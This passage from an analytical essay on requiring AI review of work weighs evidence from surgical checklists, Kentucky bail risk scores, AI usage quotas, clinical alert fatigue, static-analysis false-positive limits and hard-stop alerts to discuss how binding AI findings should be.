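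The Ontario figures also don't rule out a modest benefit. They are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Three months is a short time for a team to change how it works, and deaths after surgery are rare enough that even a large study can miss a useful effect.

Programs that trained the teams did better. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a program at US veterans' hospitals that taught operating teams to hold checklist-guided briefings. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at the 34 still waiting for it. South Carolina hospitals could volunteer for a program that helped them adapt and introduce the checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the program and went from 3.50% to 3.71%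 at the others.

Hospitals that volunteer for a long checklist program and finish it are likely to be improving in other ways too, so the South Carolina result can't show that a checklist works when it's voluntary and fails when it's compulsory. The veterans' hospitals are the better comparison, because the untrained hospitals were waiting for the training and hadn't turned it down. That comparison suggests that the training mattered more than whether anyone had a choice. Ontario could have kept its requirement and taught people how to carry it out.

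### Risk scores that judges had to consider

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether an arrested person had to pay bail to leave jail. The score predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The recommendation for people with low or moderate scores was to set no money bail, but judges could still set it.

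*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) tracked bail decisions before and after the law. As The Intercept (2020) recounts, release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate among people with low and moderate scores would have risen by 37 points, according to an analysis published by the American Constitution Society (2018). Releases actually rose only slightly, and missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose somewhat.

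Kentucky's law required judges to consider the score, but no record can show whether they did, because a judge who reads the score carefully and disagrees makes the same entry as one who never looks at it. Some of the judges who returned to old habits may therefore have had good reasons to set bail. Even so, Kentucky's experience shows that a duty to consider advice can lose much of its effect within five years without anyone breaking the rule.

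Judges already received the predicted risk before the June 2011 reform, which added an explicit recommendation only for cases scoring below a cut-off. To isolate the recommendation's effect, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares cases on both sides of the cut-off, before and after the change. It estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by about 50% in marginal cases. The data end in 2013, so they don't cover most of the period in which the effect faded.

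The prediction had stayed the same, so judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature that had designed it would take part of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score.

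AI review can also provide this kind of cover. A person who approves work after an AI review finds no problems can blame the review if the work turns out to be wrong, so approving is safer for them even if the review added no information. A mandate strengthens this excuse because the organization itself has endorsed the reviewer.

### What separates the cases

| Check | What people had to do | Proof of compliance | Result |
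|---|---|---|---|
| Drug databases | Look up the patient | Query logged by the database | Fewer patients with many prescribers |
| Statcheck | Put results through the check before publication | Published numbers that anyone can recheck | Steeper fall in inconsistencies |
| Medicare imaging | Consult software | Codes copied onto a bill | Never enforced; 6% fewer targeted orders in a trial |
| Ontario checklists | Report use of a checklist | Hospitals' own reports | No significant change in deaths or complications |
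| Kentucky risk scores | Consider a score | None that shows consideration | Early effect, more than half gone by 2016 |

One plausible explanation is that a mandate works only if people must resolve what the check finds, rather than just run it. Statcheck fits this best, since an inconsistency stays visible in the article until the author corrects it. In the imaging program and in Kentucky, people could proceed as before after receiving the advice. But the drug database laws don't fit, because they mostly required doctors to check the database and left the decision to them.

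Requiring people to look at a finding can be enough when it is precise and new to them. Few doctors who see a list of a patient's opioids from four other prescribers need an order to take it seriously. Advice that people can reasonably doubt probably needs a required response. An imaging score is advice of this kind, because it is a committee's general opinion about a patient whom the clinician has examined. Even then, the response doesn't have to be a hard stop, and requiring a response to a bad finding only adds work.

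Precision also depends on whether the tool returns an answer. Most orders in the Medicare trial program got no rating, so clinicians spent time on consultations that gave them no guidance. Current AI reviewers have the opposite problem because language models nearly always produce comments, and people who have to respond to every comment will learn to respond without thinking.

How easily people can fake compliance seems to matter at least as much. Ontario relied on hospitals to report their own compliance, and ticking a box takes less time than having the conversation it is meant to record. The imaging rule relied on a code that could be correct even if the clinician had ignored the advice or picked a reason to suit the software. When AI review runs automatically, nobody can claim that a check ran when it didn't, but people can still click past the findings.

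The five cases differ in too many ways to show which feature made the difference, but they are consistent enough to guide a first decision. An organization has good reason to require both the review and a response when a finding can be confirmed quickly, as with a failing test, a dose above the maximum or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. For broader judgments, such as whether a diagnosis is likely or a program is well designed, it is safer to make the AI's opinion optional until there is evidence that people handle it well. For both kinds of finding, staff should also get training and time, which Ontario's hospitals largely lacked.

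### Why a usage quota is different

Some employers require people to use AI without specifying what for. The Washington Post's "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire", excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), describes companies that require employees to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the Post that people can use many tokens without creating much value, and that mandates may raise productivity in the short term but later leave employees disengaged and using AI only to meet the requirement.

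Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (2026) describes the research behind these remarks. Karunakaran and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm, and those who had to use AI said it had taken the meaning out of their work. The researchers also followed two similar divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. In one, a manager presented an AI drafting tool as a way to work faster. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather do. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more than those in the first, but they also got training and time each week to experiment, so the difference can't all be attributed to the manager's pitch.

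*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on quotas. A Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 employees access to an internal AI assistant in March 2025, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned people who missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

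By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once, but many were clearly submitting queries to reach a target. Of those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Queries surged in the last days of the month, and 31% of them were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

After complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters halved it. Branches switched at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee a month, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Useful queries did not fall significantly. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff whose results the company tracked. However, these staff worked in only eight branches, and the study can't separate the effect of having more time from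 that of using the assistant better.

A review mandate applies to a particular work product, so an employee can't satisfy it with an unrelated question, and it ends once that product has been reviewed. A quota counts queries whatever they are about. Under a quota of 200 queries, an employee could ask only about the weather and still send out a dangerous report that no AI had reviewed, while a careful colleague with 40 reports to check would have to invent 160 more queries. The failure of quotas is therefore weak evidence against requiring review.

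However, managers can easily turn optional AI review into a requirement. If they judge a team by how many AI reviews it runs or how many AI comments it accepts, the team has a quota again, and its members have a reason to split their work into more pieces or accept trivial suggestions. Ontario's published compliance rates had a similar flaw, because they rewarded hospitals for ticking the box.

Requiring people to use an AI tool seems to be a good way to get them started. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an experiment at an online education company where salespeople had largely neglected an AI tool for matching teachers with prospective students. The researchers temporarily required them to use it. According to CUHK Business School, the salespeople kept using it after the requirement ended, which surprised the researchers because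 they had only wanted a fair test of the tool.

An organization could require AI review temporarily, so that skeptical staff see what it catches before they decide whether to rely on it. Continued use after the requirement ends would be a poor measure of success, though. Staff might keep running the review because it finds errors they would have missed, or because a clean result lets them stop reading the work themselves.

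## Limiting how often the AI interrupts

When an AI must review everything, staff also get false alarms about work they would not have chosen to submit. Most work is sound, so even a fairly accurate reviewer can be wrong in most of its findings. At the clinic, the AI falsely flags 10% of the correct prescriptions, and only about 30% of its findings are real. If it falsely flagged 2%, staff would see 19 false alarms instead of 95, and 68% of its findings would be real.

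Let *a* again be the AI's sensitivity, *p* the share of work products that contain an error, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

positive predictive value = *a*·*p* / (*a*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

The rarer the errors, the lower this value, even if the AI stays the same. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80%.

| Errors per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Real findings | False findings | Positive predictive value |
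|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 10 | 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |

This is also why an AI reviewer can look much better in testing than in use. If half the items in a test set contained an error, 89% of the flags raised by the reviewer with the 10% false-alarm rate would be correct.

An organization can usually cut false alarms by showing only the findings that the AI rates as most certain, but the AI then flags fewer real errors. Suppose the AI flags 80% of errors, and staff act on 60% of those correct findings and find 20% of the errors that the AI doesn't flag. They catch 52% of all errors. If the AI flags only 70% of errors under a stricter setting, and staff still find 20% of the rest, they catch more errors than before only if they act on more than about 66% of the correct findings. The case for fewer interruptions therefore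 depends on whether people respond better to the findings that remain.

### What override rates show

Prescribers override most alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Poly and colleagues (2020) reported a similar range for alerts of all kinds.

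Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts that clinicians received in outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode 82,889 (53%) of them, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Poly and colleagues list the results by type of alert, which are more informative than the averages.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
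|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Switch to a preferred drug | 85% | 57% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but by these figures they wrongly dismissed about 6% of the allergy alerts and 69% of the kidney alerts. Many allergy alerts concern a drug the patient has already taken without a reaction, so overriding them is sensible.

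A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show that staff are tired or careless. The clinic's staff would have the same 70% override rate whether they judged every finding correctly or overrode 70% of findings at random. If they overrode at random, they would fix only 12 of the 40 flagged errors and accept about 28 false alarms.

It is hard to judge whether overrides were right, and studies have reached very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) also examined interaction alerts in outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. Its researchers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the study by Nanji and colleagues, even though they had sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Across the literature, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Poly and colleagues found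 that reviewers within a single study usually agreed with one another, so different research teams probably used different standards. An organization that tracks its own overrides should therefore write down its criteria and keep them fixed.

The inappropriate overrides in the 2013 study exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction.

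Override rates also depend on what researchers count. Some count only clicks in the pop-up, while others check the patient's record for a later change. A doctor might dismiss a warning about warfarin, a blood thinner, and then lower the dose. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods, and measured acceptance rose from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66% and from 18% to 47% when researchers checked the record. Checking the record can overstate acceptance, because the doctor might have lowered the dose anyway. But a similar check would suit AI review of code or documents, where people often fix a problem without marking the comment as accepted.

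### Why people stop responding

Too many findings could make people ignore them, even if every one were right. People may also ignore findings because they have learned that few are worth reading. Making findings more accurate would remedy that distrust, even if their number stayed the same.

The 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues doesn't fully separate these explanations. It compared overload with habituation to familiar alerts, but counted uninformative alerts as part of overload. The researchers couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. These repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders about recommended care and 32% of their drug alerts.

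Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the pattern. The results for drug alerts are much less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall.

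The effect of repeated alerts is at least as consistent with learned distrust as with overload. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode later repeats of it 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Many of those later overrides may have been correct, however, since a patient who refuses a flu shot in October will often refuse it in November too.

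Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which simple overload doesn't explain. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the cause is an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs.

The evidence against habituation is also limited, because the study could follow only six new reminders over time. It cites a 2012 trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

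False alarms could lower detection through what psychologists call probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. Suppose the clinic's staff did this and couldn't tell real findings from false ones. With a positive predictive value of 30%, they would act on 30% of findings and fix 12 of the 40 errors the AI flagged. With a value of 68%, they would fix 27 of the same 40. Staff who read each finding should do better, but people who expect a false alarm have less reason to read it.

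More recent studies suggest that timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. This person would appear unaffected in a fatigue survey, even though the alerts would be achieving nothing.

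The problem extends beyond older prescribing software to wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found that 30 of 48 studies reported mainly negative effects from the monitors' alerts. In some hospitals, staff disabled the alarms.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often blame alert fatigue without measuring it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

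Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should make people override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. But in the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, override rates differed widely between types of alert. Inappropriate overrides were most common for drug interaction alerts, even though those alerts didn't have the highest override rate. Clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. If so, making the severity clearer would help more than sending fewer alerts, and filtering could remove some that matter.

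One proposal is to measure fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences on that rate. An appropriate response means acting on a finding that deserves action or overriding one that doesn't. Nobody has yet validated the measure, but it would help researchers avoid mistaking a stable difference between people for fatigue. For example, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) reported that prescribers who got more than 20 kidney alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. The prescribers who got more alerts may have become fatigued, or they may have treated different patients.

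When most findings are false, the proposed measure can stay fairly high even if staff ignore every correct finding. Suppose the clinic's staff start by acting on 32 of the 40 correct findings and rejecting 90 of the 95 false ones, so they respond appropriately to 90% of findings. A year later, they override every finding. Their rate of appropriate responses is still 70% because they reject all 95 false findings, but they no longer fix any of the errors that the AI flags. An organization should therefore report responses to correct and false findings separately.

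### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Prescribers accepted alerts on 5.3% of those orders before the change and on 7.4% afterwards. Although this was a relative increase of 39.6%, prescribers still overrode alerts on more than nine in ten of those orders.

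The number of accepted alerts fell. The reported percentages imply that prescribers canceled about 3,300 orders in response to alerts before the change and about 2,900 after it, while the hospital interrupted roughly 22,600 fewer orders. The change may have been worthwhile, but the study can't show whether the cancellations that no longer happened would have protected anyone.

The higher acceptance rate may also be due to which alerts remained. If prescribers had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would raise the overall rate without changing anyone's behavior. The hospital's earlier records didn't distinguish the two levels, so the researchers couldn't check this.

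The other types of alert are a better test of whether prescribers paid more attention, because the hospital hadn't changed them. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. This counts against the idea that removing weak alerts restores attention to the rest. However, the hospital may not have removed enough alerts. It still showed a duplicate-drug alert whenever a patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder within a day. These alerts made up 77% of the single alerts that remained.

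A later randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units was more encouraging. The units switched in random order to a system that showed alerts only for drug interactions that mattered in intensive care, and patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, also reports that the trial shortened stays in intensive care. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial is stronger evidence for showing relevant alerts than for removing irrelevant ones.

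A change in prescribing does not guarantee that patients benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Still, these results are a reason to choose which of the AI's findings to keep by the harm they prevent, since staff may readily accept findings that make little difference.

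Some checks may suit automation better than others. In the review of 69 studies, dose-range alerts improved prescribing in six of seven evaluations, and interaction alerts in five of ten. Most of the studies were of poor quality, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But it is usually easier to tell whether a dose is too high than whether a possible interaction matters, because the interaction may be harmless in a patient whom the doctor is already monitoring.

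### Severity tiers and quieter displays

An organization can sort findings into tiers and interrupt people only for the most serious, without deleting the rest, as Penda does with its red, yellow and green results. Clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted roughly this. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one said that "for things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

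That preference implies a different accuracy threshold for each tier. Interrupting someone is worthwhile if the positive predictive value, multiplied by the benefit of fixing a real error, exceeds the harm from the interruption, including distraction as well as reading time. If only 7% of findings are real, staff must read about 13 false findings for each real one. That may be a reasonable use of time for catching a tenfold overdose, but not for catching an unclear sentence.

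The evidence for tiering is mixed. Hussain and colleagues reviewed studies from 2007 to 2017 and found that sending some alerts to pharmacists instead of prescribers was the only alternative to the ordinary pop-up that seemed to raise acceptance. In studies that checked patient records for changes, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies covered those other ways, and in four of them a pharmacist received the alert first. The pharmacists could discard irrelevant alerts and explain the rest politely, so human filtering may account for much of the difference.

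Displays that don't require a response also look promising. All four studies of such displays in the review of 69 studies reported better prescribing, but none was randomized. Eight of twelve trials of interrupting alerts reported a benefit. The difference may come from study design, since before-and-after studies reported benefits more often than randomized trials did.

*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' views on alerts. The doctors complained that alerts disrupted their work and consultations, and they preferred clear color coding. They also valued alerts as reassurance that they had not missed anything significant, which may make them less likely to catch problems on their own.

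Findings that don't interrupt people still have to appear where they are working. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the company gave developers a separate list of possible bugs to work through, they fixed almost none of them. When the same kind of analysis posted its findings during code review, they fixed about 70%. During review, developers were already thinking about the code, and changing it took little extra effort. An AI reviewer could likewise show a minor finding in the margin beside the relevant sentence or line, without requiring anyone to click it away.

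### The thresholds that software companies set

Software companies have been much stricter about false alarms than hospitals. They use static analysis programs, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. Google counts a warning from these programs as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action in response, even when the bug is real. A mistaken warning doesn't count if it leads the developer to make the code clearer.

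In *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, a summary of a paper from the company, Reid writes that checks shown during code review should have less than 10% effective false positives. Checks that run during compilation, where a finding can stop the developer's work, should have none. They must also be easy to understand and fix, and must concern correctness, not style.

Google's limit for code review is demanding. Even if the clinic's staff acted on all 40 correct findings, the AI could raise no more than four false alarms across 950 correct prescriptions, a rate of less than 0.5%. Prescribers override about 80% of interaction alerts overall, which is eight times the limit.

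Facebook also measured how engineers responded to the tasks that automated systems open when software gets worse. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes how a team read hundreds of these tasks and defined a "meaningful action" as a human comment, a proposed code change or another nontrivial response. The company then merged duplicates and removed the systems that produced noisy tasks. Counting comments is sensible because an engineer may investigate a real problem and still decide against changing the code.

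Hospitals can't simply adopt the same rule. Under Google's definition, the kidney alerts in the outpatient study would be a failure, since clinicians overrode 78% of them. Yet reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate, so most of the ignored warnings deserved a response. Turning the alerts off would have reduced any fatigue, but it would also have hidden a danger that clinicians had underestimated. Hussain and colleagues note that hospitals also find it hard to justify disabling alerts because of safety concerns and pressure from patient safety groups.

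A low fix rate is best treated as a reason to investigate. *Long-term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper by Amazon researchers, explains that developers may ignore a rule's warnings because the warnings are false or because nobody can act on them. Someone can read a sample of ignored findings and decide whether to delete the check, rewrite its message or send its warnings to someone else. A minor style check can be deleted without much investigation.

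### Applying these lessons to long AI comments

A static analysis tool or a drug database has a fixed set of checks, so an organization can measure each check and switch off the bad ones. An AI reviewer has no fixed checks to switch off, and it may phrase the same objection differently every time. The organization therefore needs to create categories, such as missing test, wrong dose or unsupported claim, and require the AI to label each finding with one. It can then measure how often findings in each category are right and stop showing the categories that aren't worth the interruption. Someone should also check a sample of the labels, because the AI may put the same problem in several categories.

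Each comment should contain one claim. If an AI puts a correct warning about a dose and a mistaken remark about the diagnosis in the same comment, a single click can't record that the person accepted the warning and rejected the remark. Separate comments also let the organization interrupt the person with the warning about the dose and leave the remark about the diagnosis in the margin.

The number of findings is a poor guide to workload because findings vary in length. The clinic's 135 findings take 45 minutes if each needs 20 seconds, but four and a half hours if each needs two minutes. Each finding should start with a short statement of the problem, its location and its likely consequence. The reasoning should still be available, because people need some basis for rejecting a wrong finding.

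Limiting the number of comments can save much of this time, but it lowers sensitivity. With the best agent in the code benchmark by Yang and colleagues, showing five comments instead of ten would lower sensitivity by about five percentage points. Showing only one would lower it by another 30 points. These figures depend on how well the agent ranks its own comments, so a team should repeat the calculation on its own work before setting a limit.

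Ancker and colleagues' results on repeated alerts apply even more directly. An AI that reviews each new draft from scratch may repeat, perhaps in different words, an objection that the author has already rejected. The system should record rejected findings and omit them unless the relevant part of the work has changed. For a prescription, this includes changes in the patient's condition, because a new kidney test may show that a drug that was safe last month is now dangerous.

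The fix rate is less trustworthy for an AI reviewer than for a simple check. A developer can usually see whether a warning about an unused variable is right, but a fluent paragraph about a design flaw can persuade people even when it's wrong. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, one AI reviewer's changes broke more programs than they fixed. That reviewer would still have had a perfect fix rate if developers had accepted every change. A team that uses fix rates to decide which findings to show therefore has to check whether the accepted changes were improvements.

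Filtering also changes what an empty screen means. If the AI found six possible problems and the system hid them all because they fell below a threshold, a message such as "no issues found" would be false and would encourage the checker to stop reading. A more accurate message would state which kinds of problems the system shows and how many lower-ranked findings it has hidden, with a link to them.

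## Deciding how binding a finding is and who may overrule it

Once an organization has chosen which findings to show, it has to decide how binding each one is. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes how Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, divided its drug interaction alerts into three levels. For a less serious interaction, the system showed a note that didn't interrupt the prescriber. If serious injury was likely, the prescriber had to cancel the order or pick a reason for going ahead. If the interaction was life-threatening, the prescriber could not go ahead without discontinuing one of the two drugs.

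The full range has a few more steps.

| Form of the finding | What the checker must do to go ahead | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Nothing | The checker |
| Acknowledgement | Click to dismiss it | The checker |
| Required reason | Choose or type a reason | The checker |
| Near-hard stop | State an approved exception or call someone | The checker in listed cases, otherwise a third party |
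| Hard stop | Change the work or get permission | A third party, or nobody |

Findings lower in the table are harder to ignore, and they cause more trouble when the AI is wrong.

### A near-hard stop in Philadelphia

In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. This interaction was a strong candidate for a block. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that it was one of very few "that have been shown to matter."

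Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. When clinicians in the first group ordered one of the two drugs for a patient taking the other, a pop-up told them that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around this by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist. The second group worked under the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about such orders.

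The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the second. The gap may overstate the block's effect, because a pharmacist could call more than ten minutes after the order, and any change the clinician made then would not count. Even so, few alerts have changed prescribing this much.

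The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the first group had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The hospitals abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block so certain to work that withholding it from the second group would be unethical.

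If the first group had responded at the second group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more, but it also caused four known delays. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial's main result doesn't measure because it only counts orders. Dropping an order that the patient needed would also have counted as a desired response.

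About 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals received the two drugs together, Strom said, and the combination was warranted for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV. With an ordinary alert, the clinician decides whether a patient is one of these exceptions. The near-hard stop gave most of that decision to whoever wrote the list of exceptions, which had one entry, and to a pharmacist the clinician had to phone. The block changed behavior by giving the clinician's judgment less weight, whether that judgment was right or wrong.

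### An alert that only demanded an answer

The same group ran a second trial on warfarin and NSAIDs, anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom and colleagues assigned 1,963 clinicians either to an alert they had to answer before continuing or to the commercial system's standard alert, which required no answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

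The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so they don't cleanly compare a block with a forced answer. A doctor may also have good reason to think a few days of a painkiller will do little harm. But each trial was randomized, and together they suggest that requiring a response achieves little when any response is accepted.

### What other studies of hard stops found

Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in electronic health records. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health. Reported benefits included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

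Only four studies compared hard stops, which block an action, with soft stops, which only warn against it. In three, the hard stop worked better. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, the two worked about equally well. None of the four compared rates of patient harm. There is fairly good evidence that hard stops change what people do, but very little on whether they are safer than a firm warning.

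In three of the ten studies that reported how users felt about the blocks, users disliked them and found ways around them. At one hospital, clinicians could not finish a note until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy, so they stopped using that note template, and the purpose was recorded no more often than before. In another study, clinicians appeared to enter false values to stay below the threshold for a block. In a third, many doctors took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even if the resulting record was contradictory.

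Workarounds like these do more damage than a doctor ignoring a warning, which leaves the record accurate. They leave a false value in the record that misleads the next person who reads it. The false value would also mislead an AI reviewer, which judges the work by what the record contains.

Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had involved those staff in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. In one case, staff probably accepted the block because it seldom appeared. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* summarizes similar advice from 2023 to include physicians and pharmacists in deciding what to block.

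### When to block, and who can lift the block

A block has to clear a higher bar than an interruption, because it can also stop sound work. Let *v* be the positive predictive value of a finding. Let *g* be the additional share of real errors that people fix because they can't simply dismiss it, and *w* the share of sound work that they abandon because getting permission is too much trouble. If *B* is the benefit of fixing an error and *H* the harm of losing a sound piece of work, replacing a soft stop with a block is worthwhile when:

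*v*·*g*·*B* > (1 − *v*)·*w*·*H*

Suppose that staff at the clinic whose AI raises 40 correct findings and 95 false ones fix 32 of the errors under a soft stop and all 40 under a block, but that the block also leads them to give up on one in ten of the 95 correct prescriptions the AI wrongly flagged. With the block, the clinic fixes eight more errors, but nine or ten patients don't get a drug they should have had. If the AI raised only 19 false alarms, about two patients would go without. The figures for abandoned work are invented, and an organization would have to measure its own, since abandoned orders seldom leave a record.

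The harm from a delay varies even more than the accuracy of the findings. Holding a manuscript for a day until an editor overrules an AI reviewer does little harm, but a fix for a failing payment system can't wait an hour. It therefore makes sense for the same kind of finding to block work in one setting and only produce a warning in another.

This favors letting AI reviewers block work only when someone can write the rule down in advance, such as a maximum dose or a test that must pass. Even if the AI notices the breach, people can argue about whether the rule applies, and they can list exceptions. An open-ended opinion that a design is poor or a diagnosis unlikely gives them nothing as definite to dispute. If such an opinion blocks the work, the author may find it easiest to reword and resubmit it until the AI passes it, a workaround like the false values in hospital records.

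Every block needs someone who can lift it. In the Philadelphia trial that was the pharmacist, who knew about drug interactions but not necessarily about the patient. The person should understand the subject, be reachable whenever people do the work, and look at the work as well as the finding. A supervisor who sees only the finding will tend to agree with it, so the AI's opinion counts twice. Seniority alone doesn't ensure any of this, whether the rule is a hospital's or a sign-off requirement like the one reported at Amazon.

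For urgent work, the author should be able to go ahead at once and answer for it afterwards. Some authors will misuse that option, but an organization can review every use of it. It is harder to review the harm done when urgent work is held up, such as when patients never receive a treatment.

### What people enter when they must give a reason

Requiring a reason for an override is stricter than a warning but weaker than a block. The checker still makes the decision, but having to give a reason is supposed to prompt second thoughts and create a useful record. That record is often worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where physicians had to choose a reason from a menu. In 43% of cases they chose "physician approved override," which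 only restates that they overrode the alert. In another 38% they chose the menu's no-reason entry. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "CCCC."

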